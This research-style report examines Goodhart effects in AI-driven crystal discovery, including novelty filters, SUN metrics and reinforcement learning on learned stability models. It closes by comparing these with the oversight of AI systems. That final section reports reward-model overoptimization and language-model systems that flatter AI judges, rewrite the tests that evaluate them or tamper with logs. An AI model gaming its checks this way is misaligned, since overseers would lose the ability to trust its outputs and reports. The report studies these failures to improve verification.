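The dispute over novelty would remain even if the product were exactly TaCr₂O₆. Tantalum and chromium oxides form a solid solution, in which the proportions of the two metals can vary continuously within one crystal structure. Juelsholt reports that the rutile structure persists from pure CrO₂ up to a tantalum share of about 65%. Both TaCr₂O₆ and his refitted composition are well inside that range.

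He acknowledges that chemists disagree about whether a new point in such a series is a new material. He thinks it can be an important result if the combination of elements, the structure or that region of the series is unexplored, or if the exact proportions give the best properties. Without such conditions, researchers could claim almost unlimited discoveries from one known series, as in the Ln₃Co example.

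This is a better test than whether anyone has published the same formula, because it depends on what chemists learn from the result. TaCr₂O₆ fails the first condition, since chemists had already explored this series. It doesn't clearly meet the second, because its one estimated modulus is lower than the value reported for a neighbouring composition, which is no evidence of a special ratio. Measuring several compositions in the same way could still reveal one. For now, the synthesis supports only the claim that MatterGen proposed a plausible composition in a known series and that a laboratory made an oxide from that series.

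### What failed

The evidence does not point to a failure of computed stability. DFT placed TaCr₂O₆ slightly above the hull, and the laboratory obtained a disordered crystal with the same basic structure and a similar composition. The calculation did not predict the disorder, but this is a documented limit of the method. The four attempts also cannot show whether hull distance became a worse guide under stricter selection, because all four targets had passed the same cut-off and one success in four is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 80%.

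The novelty filter kept only candidates for which the program found no match, so any known compound that the program missed stayed on the list. The filter removed 1,645 of 2,196 candidates, leaving 551. If, for illustration, it caught 95% of the duplicates and known compounds, it would have missed about 87, or 16% of the remaining candidates. That would be a Goodhart effect on novelty. Of the four final candidates, one was already known and another belonged to a known series. Four is too few to estimate a rate, but a chemist could search the literature for all 75 compounds that reached the last stage and compare the result with that for a sample from before the novelty filter.

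The team knew about the gap beforehand, since it had described the treatment of proportions as an open question. Accurate wording would remove the complaint that Microsoft presented a member of an old series as a novel material, but it would not correct the structure model, in which the atoms do not move, or settle how much tantalum the sample contains. Those two problems arose in the laboratory analysis, which came after the AI model and the stability calculation.

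Relaxing the novelty check's limit on proportions would catch more cases like this one. A small change would not be enough, because even Juelsholt's refitted composition has 14% less tantalum than the known compound and would still pass as new. Ignoring the proportions of interchangeable metals would catch it, but would also reject ordered compounds that exist only at one ratio. It would be safer to flag candidates that differ from a known compound only in these proportions, and have a chemist look up the whole series before synthesis.

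## Crystal generators filtered or rewarded for stability

MatterGen's developers generated crystals first and discarded the unstable ones afterwards. Several groups now also use stability as a reward while training the generator. A filter can only select from the crystals that the generator already tends to propose, whereas a reward changes what it proposes. Goodhart's law applies most literally to rewards, because training favours anything that raises the score, including errors in the stability calculation.

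### Simple baselines and a cheap filter

Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, compared four generative models with two older methods, random enumeration and ion exchange. Random enumeration puts randomly chosen elements into one of 1,783 known structure types and keeps only formulas in which the elements' usual charges balance. Ion exchange starts from a stable compound in the Materials Project and swaps some of its ions for others that often replace them in experimental records.

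The generative models were CrystaLLM, a language model that writes crystal-structure files; FTCP, which encodes crystals as lists of numbers and samples near known materials; and two diffusion models, CDVAE and MatterGen. The main comparison used versions trained only on Materials Project crystals, so MatterGen had much less training data than usual.

For each method, Szymanski and Bartel ran DFT on 500 crystals that were absent from the Materials Project. They counted a crystal as stable only if it was on or below the hull. They then repeated the test with a filter. They discarded every crystal that the learned model CHGNet predicted to be above the hull, then ran DFT on 500 of the rest.

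| Method | Proposals new to the Materials Project | Median hull distance of new crystals (meV/atom) | Stable, no filter | Stable, after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random enumeration | 99% | 409 | 1.4% | 7.6% |
| Ion exchange | 72% | 85 | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| CrystaLLM | 98% | 442 | 2.4% | 17.0% |
| FTCP | 38% | 205 | 2.0% | 22.4% |
| CDVAE | 96% | 207 | 1.8% | 3.8–8.8% |
| MatterGen | 92% | 188 | 3.0% | 3.8–8.8% |

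Without the filter, ion exchange was clearly the best source of stable crystals. It produced 46 out of 500, compared with 15 for MatterGen. The generative models produced between 9 and 15 each, too small a difference to rank them. Training MatterGen on more data raised its rate to 5.4%. Under a looser cut-off of 100 meV per atom, 58% of the ion-exchange crystals passed, compared with 11–20% for the generative models.

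However, ion exchange can never produce a new structure type. Between 1% and 8% of each generative model's new crystals had a structure that matched no known type, and none of these was on the hull. Szymanski and Bartel conclude that the models need to balance stability and structural novelty better. But there were only about 90 such crystals, and at the models' overall stability rates one would expect about two to be stable, so finding none could easily be bad luck. An experiment with FTCP gives better evidence of a trade-off. When Szymanski and Bartel sampled further from known materials, the share of new crystals rose to 95%, but the share of stable ones fell to 1% or less.

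The filter improved every method, raising the stable share elevenfold for FTCP but less than twofold for ion exchange. Many of the ion-exchange crystals were already near the hull, where a learned model's errors matter most. For the diffusion models, CHGNet's average error was about 155 meV per atom, compared with 47 for ion exchange. Szymanski and Bartel suspect that the diffusion models propose crystals unlike those in CHGNet's training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the error for random enumeration was almost as large (139 meV per atom) and the filter still raised its stable share fivefold.

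Between 78% and 96% of the crystals that passed the CHGNet stability filter were unstable according to DFT. On Matbench Discovery, about half of CHGNet's predictions of stability were correct, but 15% of all the crystals in that pool were stable. A filter's hit rate for one generator therefore can't be applied to another. The study used only one filter setting, so it doesn't show whether a stricter one would have helped more.

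Generative models had a clearer advantage when the target was a property with plenty of training data. When the target was a band gap near 3 electronvolts (the band gap is the energy needed to free an electron to carry current), FTCP came within 0.5 electronvolts 61% of the time, compared with 37% for ion exchange. When the target was a bulk modulus of at least 300 GPa, a stiffness few known materials reach, random enumeration followed by a learned filter did best, succeeding 15% of the time. But only about 2% of the crystals from any of the targeted methods were stable in that test. Ion exchange lost most of the advantage it had when stability was the only aim and 9.2% of its crystals were stable.

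### How the SUN rate is calculated

Developers usually compare generators by their SUN rate. Each crystal gets a score of 0 or 1 for each of three tests, and the scores are multiplied:

$$\mathrm{SUN}(x) = S(x)\,U(x)\,N(x)$$

$S$ is 1 if the hull distance is within a cut-off, usually 100 meV per atom. $U$ is 1 if the crystal matches none of those generated before it, and $N$ is 1 if it matches none in the training data. The SUN rate is the average of the product of $S$, $U$ and $N$ over all generated crystals.

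In *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling*, Negishi, Park and colleagues (2025) point out that the hard cut-off for stability discards most of the information in the energy. A crystal at 110 meV per atom scores the same as one at 1,000, and a crystal at 90 scores the same as one on the hull. A model can therefore raise its SUN rate by moving many crystals from 110 to 90 meV, a change smaller than the typical error of DFT. Moving them from 90 to zero, a much larger improvement, would not raise the rate at all.

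The tests for uniqueness and novelty have a similar weakness. The standard matching program treats any two crystals with different formulas as different, however alike their elements are. Negishi and colleagues found that, for the seven generators they tested, it mostly just compared formulas. A crystal can therefore pass as novel because of a trivial change in the ratio of two similar metals, as happened with many of GNoME's entries. The uniqueness score also depends on the order the program reads the crystals in, although reshuffling 10,000 CDVAE crystals changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

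To address these problems, Negishi and colleagues proposed a continuous version:

$$\mathrm{cSUN}(x) = cS(x)^{w_S}\,cU(x)^{w_U}\,cN(x)^{w_N}$$

The stability score $cS$ is 1 on the hull and falls linearly to 0 at 429 meV per atom above it. $cU$ is the average distance from the crystal to the others in the batch, and $cN$ is the distance to the nearest crystal in the training data. Both distances combine the chemical similarity of the elements with the spacing of the atoms. Users can adjust how much each part matters by changing the exponents.

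This version gives partial credit to crystals just above the usual cut-off, which is reasonable because about 20% of the crystals listed as synthesised in the Materials Project are more than 100 meV per atom above the hull. But the scale is very generous, because a crystal at 200 meV still gets more than half the stability score, while Sun and colleagues found 90% of known metastable crystals within 67 meV of the hull. Negishi and colleagues warn against reading the score as a probability of synthesis. Smoothing the score also doesn't correct the underlying energy, which is still that of an ordered crystal at absolute zero.

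### High scores for implausible crystals

Because DFT is slow, many developers have relied on faster measures. *A Chemically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Generative Models in Materials Discovery* (Veillon, Klipfel and colleagues, 2026) tested such measures by damaging known crystals, shifting their atoms by up to 1.5 ångströms and distorting their cells. One common measure, validity, only requires that no two atoms be closer than 0.5 ångströms. Another, precision, is the share of crystals whose numerical fingerprints resemble those of the reference data.

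For crystals from the OQMD, the harshest treatment left atoms typically 1.1 ångströms from their DFT-relaxed positions, a large displacement given that neighbouring atoms are often only two or three ångströms apart. Yet 98% of the damaged crystals were still valid, and precision was 99.8%. Recall, which measures how much of the reference data the crystals cover, fell to 58%, so the damage was detectable with some measures that need little computation.

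The same problem appeared with real generators. CDVAE, retrained on the Materials Project, looked nearly perfect on validity (100%), precision (97%) and recall (97%), but its SUN rate was 0.0%.

The SUN rate also depends on how it is calculated. Earlier work had reported about 14% for CDVAE. Veillon and colleagues think small differences in DFT settings most likely explain why their own result differs. They also calculated energies without first letting the atoms relax, which makes fewer crystals count as stable, and they trained CDVAE on different data. SUN rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the calculations match.

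### Training a generator on hull distance

Cao and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Materials Design*, trained a generator directly on hull distance. Their model, CrystalFormer, writes a crystal as a sequence of symbols for its symmetry, elements, atomic positions and cell dimensions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates samples, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring samples more likely. Cao and Wang maximised

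$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x) - \tau \ln \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right], \qquad r(x) = -E_{\text{hull}}(x)$$

where $E_{\text{hull}}$ is the hull distance, $p_\theta(x)$ the probability that the model generates crystal $x$, and $p_{\text{base}}(x)$ the same probability before this training. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and $\tau$ sets its strength. DFT would have been too slow, so a learned model called Orb calculated the energies.

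The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\tau}$$

Cao and Wang used $\tau = 0.1$ with energies in electronvolts per atom. At the optimum, lowering a crystal's calculated hull distance by 100 meV therefore makes it 2.7 times as likely to be generated. An error in Orb has the same effect as a real difference. In the invented pool from earlier, if the reward kept rising below the hull and the flawed 5% of candidates looked 200 meV too stable, they would grow to 28% of the output. Halving $\tau$, which makes the optimization stronger, would raise their share to 74%.

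The formula also shows that, at the optimum, the reward only reweights crystals that the original model could already generate, like a filter with a gradual cut-off. But a filter can select a rare crystal only if the model happens to generate it, while training can make that crystal common. A flaw that affects one crystal in a million would hardly matter when filtering 10,000 samples, but it could dominate the output of a generator trained towards it. Recatala-Gomez and colleagues note that learned energy models are mostly trained on crystals near equilibrium and may be less accurate elsewhere, so their errors could be larger where training pushes the generator.

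By Orb's estimate, training raised the share of crystals less than 100 meV per atom above the hull from 44.7% to 73.4%. The SUN rate rose much less, from 15.3% to 21.6%. The gap suggests that more than three quarters of the extra stable crystals were duplicates or already in the training data, which is unsurprising because the reward contained no term for novelty. Cao and Wang also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own stable samples, which raised the SUN rate to 18.3%. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have done better because it concentrates on the highest-scoring regions, whereas ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model to cover all the good examples. Concentrating on those regions can also reduce the variety of crystals generated.

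Cao and Wang used Orb both to compute the reward and to evaluate the results, so the improvement might partly reflect Orb's errors. They ran DFT only on crystals from a second experiment, which rewarded a high band gap multiplied by a high dielectric constant (a measure of how strongly a material responds to an electric field). They used Orb to remove unstable samples, then ran DFT on the 50 remaining crystals with the highest predicted scores. They list 26 that were also within 100 meV per atom of the hull according to DFT. If all 50 were different crystals, about half passed the stability check with Orb but failed it with DFT. On Matbench Discovery, 92% of the crystals that ORB v2, a model from the same family, predicted to be stable were stable, which suggests that strong selection for another property can make a stability filter much less reliable.

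The 26 crystals are also similar to one another. Caesium appears in 22 of them, and the top six differ only in which rare-earth element they contain. All but two were already in the training data. The similarity may not come from exploiting an error, because Cao and Wang give sound chemical reasons why fluorine widens the band gap and caesium raises the dielectric constant, and they restricted the search to one type of symmetry. But they warn that a faulty reward could produce crystals that score well but fail in DFT or in the laboratory.

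Other groups have used weaker proxies. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), the systems MatInvent and RLFEF both reward low formation energy, which does not account for competing compounds. The survey recommends reporting the variety of the generated crystals as well as their physical quality. The MatInvent paper, *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2025), describes the method as robust "even with low-precision rewards". But maximising an imprecise reward is no evidence that the crystals are good, and the paper proposes predictors that estimate their own uncertainty as a future improvement. *CrystalGym* (2025), a benchmark that rewards other properties, avoids overclaiming by stating that its crystals may be neither stable nor easy to make.

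### Nine hundred versions of CsHg₅

The clearest signs of exploitation come from rewards that included novelty. In *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*, Park and Walsh (2025) trained a diffusion model called Chemeleon2 on a weighted sum of rewards for stability, "creativity" (being unique and novel) and diversity. Before this training, 15.9% of its crystals met the SUN criteria. A learned energy model again supplied the stability score. Park and Walsh checked this model against DFT on 1,000 crystals and found errors below 100 meV per atom for those near the hull. They considered this reliable enough for training, but an error of 100 meV per atom is as large as the stability cut-off.

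Without the diversity reward, the model collapsed onto nearly identical compositions, repeating one favourable formula with slight changes to the cell and atomic positions. Each version counted as stable, unique and novel, so the model scored well without finding anything different. This is a Goodhart failure on novelty, which the diversity reward largely prevented.

Negishi and colleagues then trained the same model on the SUN score and on their continuous version of it, and compared the results with those of a model trained on Park and Walsh's full reward. They generated 10,000 crystals from each and calculated the energies with a learned model, MACE-MPA-0.

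| Reward during training | SUN rate | Average continuous score | Different formulas | Most frequent formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Walsh's reward | 26.5% | 0.17 | 6,807 | K (37 times) |
| SUN | 42.7% | 0.31 | 4,067 | Gd₅Ir₂ (611 times) |
| Continuous SUN | 4.8% | 0.54 | 287 | CsHg₅ (900 times) |
| Continuous SUN with $w_U = 10$ | 39.5% | 0.56 | 1,980 | AcScPd₂ (147 times) |

Training on SUN produced the highest SUN rate but 40% fewer formulas than Park and Walsh's reward. Training on the continuous score reduced variety much more. It also tripled the continuous score while the SUN rate fell to 4.8%, even though the two scores are supposed to measure the same thing. MatterGen's crystals had not been optimized for either score. When one that passed the SUN test was compared with one that failed, the one that passed had the higher continuous score 67% of the time. The scores were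 therefore only loosely related to begin with, but optimizing the continuous score nearly eliminated crystals that passed the SUN test.

Negishi and colleagues call it unrealistic that one formula would have 611 or 900 new stable structures. They suspect the batch size caused the repetition. During training, the program compared each crystal only with the other 159 in its batch, so repeating the same formula in every batch brought little penalty. Giving uniqueness ten times the weight restored much of the variety and raised the SUN rate to 39.5%. Comparing new crystals with earlier batches might help further, but would take more memory and computing time.

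Negishi and colleagues also list the three most frequent formulas for each reward. Of the nine from the three runs trained on SUN or its continuous version, six contain actinium, a flaw that no measure of diversity would catch. Actinium is one of the radioactive elements whose presence in GNoME's list Cheetham and Seshadri criticised. Chemists have studied few actinium compounds, so new ones may score well on novelty, and they may look more stable than they are because competing compounds are missing from the comparison. None of the rewards accounted for whether anyone could obtain the ingredients.

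### The experiment that is missing

None of these reinforcement-learning results includes an attempt to make the crystals, so nobody knows whether rewarding stability makes hull distance a worse guide to synthesis. The evidence for Goodhart's law is stronger for novelty, since training on SUN or its continuous version raised the score while the model repeated itself more. The failed DFT checks in Cao and Wang's second experiment are a warning about stability, but that experiment didn't reward it. The filter results contain no similar warning, since filtering improved every generator that Szymanski and Bartel tested.

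Specialists knew about the general risk. Park and Walsh designed their diversity reward to prevent collapse, and Cao and Wang discussed faulty rewards. The size of the effect was harder to foresee, and Negishi and colleagues had expected the continuous score to improve results on the ordinary SUN test too. Researchers reporting stability figures should state that a learned model estimated the energies, but this would not fix repetitive output, such as 900 versions of CsHg₅.

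A direct test would train copies of one generator with several strengths of reward. Researchers would also filter the original generator's output until its predicted hull distances matched those of each trained copy. They could then use DFT, which needs only computing time, to check whether the trained copies' crystals fail more often than filtered crystals with the same predicted stability. A laboratory would then remove duplicates and known compounds, draw targets at random from each group and try to make them with equal effort, without knowing which group each target came from. It would report every failure and count disordered products separately.

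About 80 targets per group would be enough to distinguish a success rate of 40% from one of 20% fairly reliably. At the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, testing two groups would take about seven weeks. If the success rate fell as the reward became stronger, while predicted stability kept improving, that would be direct evidence of a Goodhart failure on synthesis.

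## What the dispute can show about overseeing AI systems

Developers increasingly use AI systems for work that people cannot check in full, including scientific research, so they rely on an automatic checker or a quick human review to judge which outputs are good. A common argument in AI safety is that optimizing hard enough against such an imperfect check produces work that passes but is worthless. GNoME's list, which includes many probably disordered crystals and trivial variations on known compounds, looks like an example.

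Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, come closest to drawing this comparison. They cite GNoME as a case of Goodhart's law and write that materials scientists describe its outputs as "largely unsynthesizable and lacking utility". That goes further than Cheetham and Seshadri, the critics they cite, who questioned the crystals' usefulness but found the compositions credible overall. Thais and colleagues also say they are concerned about the erosion of science, not superintelligence. Extending the comparison to the oversight of powerful AI systems is therefore an inference that depends on how closely a stability screen resembles the checkers AI developers use.

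### The 2022 experiment and its successors

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the standard experiment on this question. Developers were already training language models with a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Testing whether harder optimization harms real quality would have required a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of the humans and called its score "gold". They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

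As optimization increased, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. For the best of $n$ answers, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ determines how soon the decline sets in. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has vanished at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it with a run up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization.

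Normally distributed random errors, like those in the first invented pool, could not have caused the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes answers beyond the range the proxy learned from. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

Later work has replaced the artificial gold score with correct answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer school mathematics problems and used a reward model to select the highest-scoring of $N$ attempts. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $N = 512$. On a set of harder reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, so nearly all the selected answers were wrong. But this reward model was poor at scoring answers to begin with. On all three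 benchmarks, selecting the most typical-looking answer gave better results than selecting the one with the highest score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and tested how much additional training data would help. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by only 40%. The exact formula is uncertain. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well, but growth in proportion to the data fitted far worse. Aouad and colleagues still used a model as the gold standard, and they approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers.

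Selecting outputs with an imperfect checker does not always make true quality rise and then fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that for a broad class of selection methods, including the best of $n$, true quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A score can also rise without any change in quality. Wahi describes a revised prompt that led a system to mimic the wording of the expected rationale in its explanations. The score for matching that rationale rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system did not identify defects any more precisely.

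### No such curve exists for synthesis

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design left out a second gap, between the labels and what people want. Crystal discovery has the same three levels. The learned energy model corresponds to the proxy, DFT to the gold score, and a laboratory's results to what people want. This mapping is an inference, but it helps show which parts of the problem researchers have measured.

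Researchers have measured a good deal about how the learned model compares with DFT. On Matbench Discovery, the 10,000 crystals that one model ranked as most stable had a higher hit rate than its other picks, which corresponds to the rising part of the 2022 curve. The closest match to the falling part is Negishi and colleagues' finding that training on a continuous score cut the ordinary SUN rate to 4.8%. But both of those scores come from calculations.

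No materials study appears to have measured such a curve against synthesis. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate that could serve as one point on it. The team ranked unmade crystals from GNoME and two other databases by a learned synthesizability score, then tried to make 16 targets and succeeded with seven in three days of experiments. With only 16 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%, and without a less strictly chosen group for comparison, the result can't show whether selection helped or hurt. The A-Lab's results have the same limitation.

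Language-model researchers can draw these curves because they can check answers against their gold standard quickly. Aouad and colleagues tested their proxies on more than a million answers, whereas testing each crystal requires a recipe, a furnace and someone to interpret the result. The lack of such a curve for crystals is therefore not evidence for or against a Goodhart failure. Anyone who cites GNoME to show that optimization makes a proxy useless is assuming a decline that nobody has observed.

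### Which parts of the problem carry over

The clearest similarity between materials discovery and AI oversight is that a check can miss the same kind of error every time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward signals as compressed versions of what people want, so very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. Similarly, a stability calculation can give an ordered structure a low energy whether or not the real material would be ordered. Repeating the calculation doesn't catch this error, and neither does averaging ten models trained on its results.

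AI can also propose crystals faster than labs can test them. At the A-Lab's pace, trying to make all 381,000 GNoME crystals would take about 300 years. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, calls the gap between scientific output and people's ability to verify it the verification gap, and suggests that AI agents could widen it by a factor of between 250 and 30,000 within five years. Mo gets this range by extrapolating the length of the tasks that agents can complete and holding human checking capacity constant. Task length is a rough proxy for the amount of work that needs checking, and AI tools could speed up some of the checking, so the range is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

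The GNoME case also suggests that a long list is easier to audit than it looks, because the sample needed to estimate how common a fault is barely depends on the list's length. Cheetham and Seshadri's random sample of ten was enough to show that most entries probably had a known relative. A bad crystal wastes some furnace time, so the average quality of the list matters. Small samples are less reassuring for AI oversight when errors are rare but serious. If one AI output in 10,000 could do serious harm, a random sample of 300 would miss the problem 97% of the time.

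Outsiders found most of the errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which reviews how AI systems exploit flaws in their objectives, says that science is also vulnerable to such gaming but has strong correctives, including independent replication, experiments and expert scrutiny. These correctives worked in materials science, though slowly. Leeman and colleagues published their critique of the A-Lab within six weeks, but the formal correction took more than two years.

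The critics also worked under favourable conditions. The teams had published structure files and diffraction data that critics could use to reanalyse the results, and chemists could compare those results with decades of earlier reports. Mo cites an evaluation of two automated research systems in which faults such as cherry-picked benchmarks were easy to overlook in the finished paper and could be found only by checking the logs and code. If an AI system worked in an area with no earlier record, or its developer kept the data private, outsiders would have much less evidence with which to check its results.

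### Where the analogy breaks down

DFT's errors do not change in response to the crystals that people test with it, so researchers can measure them once and correct for them. Developers of language models, by contrast, often retrain the reward model on the new model's outputs, and Wang and colleagues argue that the two models can develop shared blind spots. GNoME's energy network did learn from its own candidates, but the energies it trained on came from DFT each time. A fixed checker still does not guarantee safety, because the proxies in the 2022 experiment were also fixed and the gold score fell.

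A crystal generator also contains no model of the checker. Wang and colleagues describe language-model systems that flatter an AI judge, rewrite the tests that are supposed to evaluate them or tamper with logs. GNoME's search could do none of this. Even the generator that produced 900 versions of CsHg₅ only moved towards whatever raised its score. The crystals are therefore evidence about errors that arise from search alone. They can't show how reliable a checker would be against a system that can work out how the checker operates, which is the case that most worries AI safety researchers.

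People also wrote the claims, including the descriptions of the crystals as "materials known to humanity" and of the A-Lab's products as "novel". If DeepMind and the Berkeley team had described their results more cautiously, much of the dispute would not have arisen, even with the same lists. In the safety argument, by contrast, the AI system produces both the work and the account of how good it is. The A-Lab's software for reading diffraction patterns comes closest to this, since it automatically judged whether a synthesis had succeeded and the laboratory acted on the result. The team's later manual check confirmed most of those judgments, though outside critics dispute many of them.

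These differences strengthen the comparison in one respect and weaken it in another. Crystal screening is easier to oversee than a capable AI system, and well-informed people still overstated its results. But the part of the process most like optimization against a checker held up fairly well where anyone could test it. Most of the evidence from crystals also concerns work that passed its checks but was less valuable than its presentation implied, whereas the safety argument depends on worthless work passing.

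### Stability checks and proof checkers

The danger of optimizing hard against a check depends on what passing the check establishes. A formal proof checker, such as the program Lean, is at the opposite extreme from a learned reward model. It verifies that every step of a proof written in a precise language follows from the axioms by permitted rules. The comparison in this table is an inference from how each check works.

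| Check | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | The answer resembles answers that people preferred | Whether it is true or useful |
| Comparison with a known final answer | The final answer is right | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| Stability calculation | No mixture of the phases considered has a lower computed energy at absolute zero | Missing phases, disorder, synthesis, novelty, usefulness |
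| Formal proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement is the intended one, is new or matters |

A stability result can change when a new competitor appears, as it did when AX₃ left the hull in the imaginary two-element system. A checked proof, by contrast, stays valid however many other theorems people prove. Testing more candidates also gives more chances to find one that DFT misjudges, but repeated attempts won't get a false statement past a proof checker unless the checker has a bug or the axioms contradict each other.

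Mo gives an example of what a reliable check makes possible. Neural networks found patterns in knot theory that suggested new conjectures, which mathematicians then proved. Nobody needed to understand how the networks had found the patterns, because the proofs established the results. Mo argues that fields without proofs need other ways to verify such work.

Checking only final answers is a weaker safeguard than it looks because, as Wang and colleagues point out, rewarding correct answers while ignoring the steps encourages guesswork and invented reasoning. A proof checker avoids this by verifying every step, but it doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving. A system rewarded for the number of theorems it proves could produce many trivial variations on known results, much as GNoME's search produced variations on known crystals. Likewise, perfectly accurate stability calculations would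 not have answered the complaints about novelty and usefulness.

### Did the number of stable materials become a target?

This report has so far treated overclaiming and Goodhart's law as alternative explanations. They could be connected if laboratories and journals came to treat the number of "stable materials" as a measure of success. Researchers would then try to maximise a count that once gave a rough idea of progress, and the exaggeration would itself be a Goodhart effect, in how people report results rather than in how crystals are selected.

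*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how this happens in organisations. When England's health service set targets for emergency department waiting times, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, and others kept patients queuing in ambulances. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been. The paper also lists forms of gaming that researchers had documented under Soviet production targets, including results that cluster just past a threshold and neglect of anything the target didn't cover.

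Thais and colleagues don't discuss materials science, so applying their account to it is an inference, but several facts fit. DeepMind's announcement led with 2.2 million crystals, although only 381,000 were on the final hull. Developers can raise the usual SUN rate by moving crystals just inside its stability cut-off. Neither figure accounts for disorder or usefulness. Thais and colleagues argue more generally that publication metrics are by-products of science, not measures of understanding, and that science's systems for hiring, funding and peer review were not designed for widespread use of AI.

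Exaggerated results can gain prominence without anyone acting in bad faith. If journals and reporters favour the projects with the most impressive numbers, they will tend to pick those whose numbers most exaggerate the real progress, just as the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win an auction. Khalaf and colleagues use this "winner's curse" to explain how selection misleads language-model developers, and it applies to selection by editors too.

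One objection to the institutional reading is that it stretches Goodhart's law to cover every exaggeration that benefits someone. Companies oversold their products long before anyone measured discovery by counting crystals, and a team could overclaim about a single compound with no metric involved. The definition that Manheim and Garrabrant use requires optimization to make an existing relationship between proxy and goal collapse. Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions are stricter. They require a measurable goal and include an outcome called "no Goodhart", in which the proxy stays informative however hard people optimize for it. The institutional reading has no agreed measure of progress in materials science, so it is hard to say what result would count against it.

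Applying the law to institutions is reasonable, since it began as an observation about them. Thomas and Uminsky recount that central banks in the early 1970s chose targets that had a stable relationship with inflation, and that in most cases the relationship broke down once they did so. The materials version lacks a comparable record from before and after the measure became a target. Researchers could try to build one by taking the lists of stable compounds published each year and checking what share of each list laboratories had made within, say, five years. A falling share as the lists grew longer and more prominent would support the institutional reading, though researchers would have to allow for how many compounds chemists had tried to make. Until someone does this, the institutional reading is a plausible account of motives with little direct evidence.

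### Two diagnoses, two sets of remedies

If the proxy is failing under selection, the remedy is a better proxy or less selection. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in science, calls stability "a necessary starting point" and recommends that generators account for disorder, energy barriers and stability under a range of conditions. It also suggests favouring materials that are stable throughout a region of compositions rather than at one exact ratio. Following that suggestion might have led MatterGen's developers to treat TaCr₂O₆ as one member of a series.

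Better proxies also have limits. *Beyond Structure* (2026) reports that synthesizability filters added after generation correlate only weakly with how hard a material is to make. *Inverse Design of Inorganic Compounds with Generative AI* (2026) calls synthesizability "poorly correlated with stability". This can be consistent with the finding that most known crystals lie close to the hull, because a correlation weakens among candidates that have already passed a stability filter. Results from Aouad and colleagues suggest that the gains from more training data may shrink quickly, although nobody has tested their formula on materials.

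Yu and colleagues offer a different improvement. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to ordinary answers, and lowered an answer's score when the prediction was poor, since a poor prediction suggests that the answer is unfamiliar. With this penalty, accuracy on the school mathematics problems fell only from a peak of 82.6% to 81.1% at $N = 512$. A similar penalty might remove crystals like TbSmF₃₀, but it would also penalize the real but unusual compounds that a search for new materials is supposed to find.

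Researchers could reduce selection pressure on crystals by searching fewer near-identical variations, for example by treating the rare earths as one element, or by drawing laboratory targets at random from everything that passes the stability cut-off. Loosening the cut-off instead would let in more unstable compounds. For language models, Khalaf and colleagues developed a method that finds the point at which further selection starts to do harm. The method needs true scores as well as proxy scores, so a laboratory would have to make some crystals before anyone could apply it to synthesis.

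If the problem is overclaiming, none of this is necessary, and the remedy is a standard for what people may claim. *Physics-Informed and Knowledge-Driven Generative AI for Autonomous Discovery* (2026) proposes treating computer-generated materials as hypotheses until experiments confirm them. Google met that standard in its reply to 404 Media, where it used the term "candidate materials", but not in its original announcement. Journals could require a success rate from an independent laboratory, for randomly chosen targets, before a paper describes a list of crystals as discoveries. Mo suggests a similar division of effort for research by AI agents, with automatic checks on everything, human review of random samples and full review of important claims. A named person would also be responsible for verifying each contribution by an AI system.

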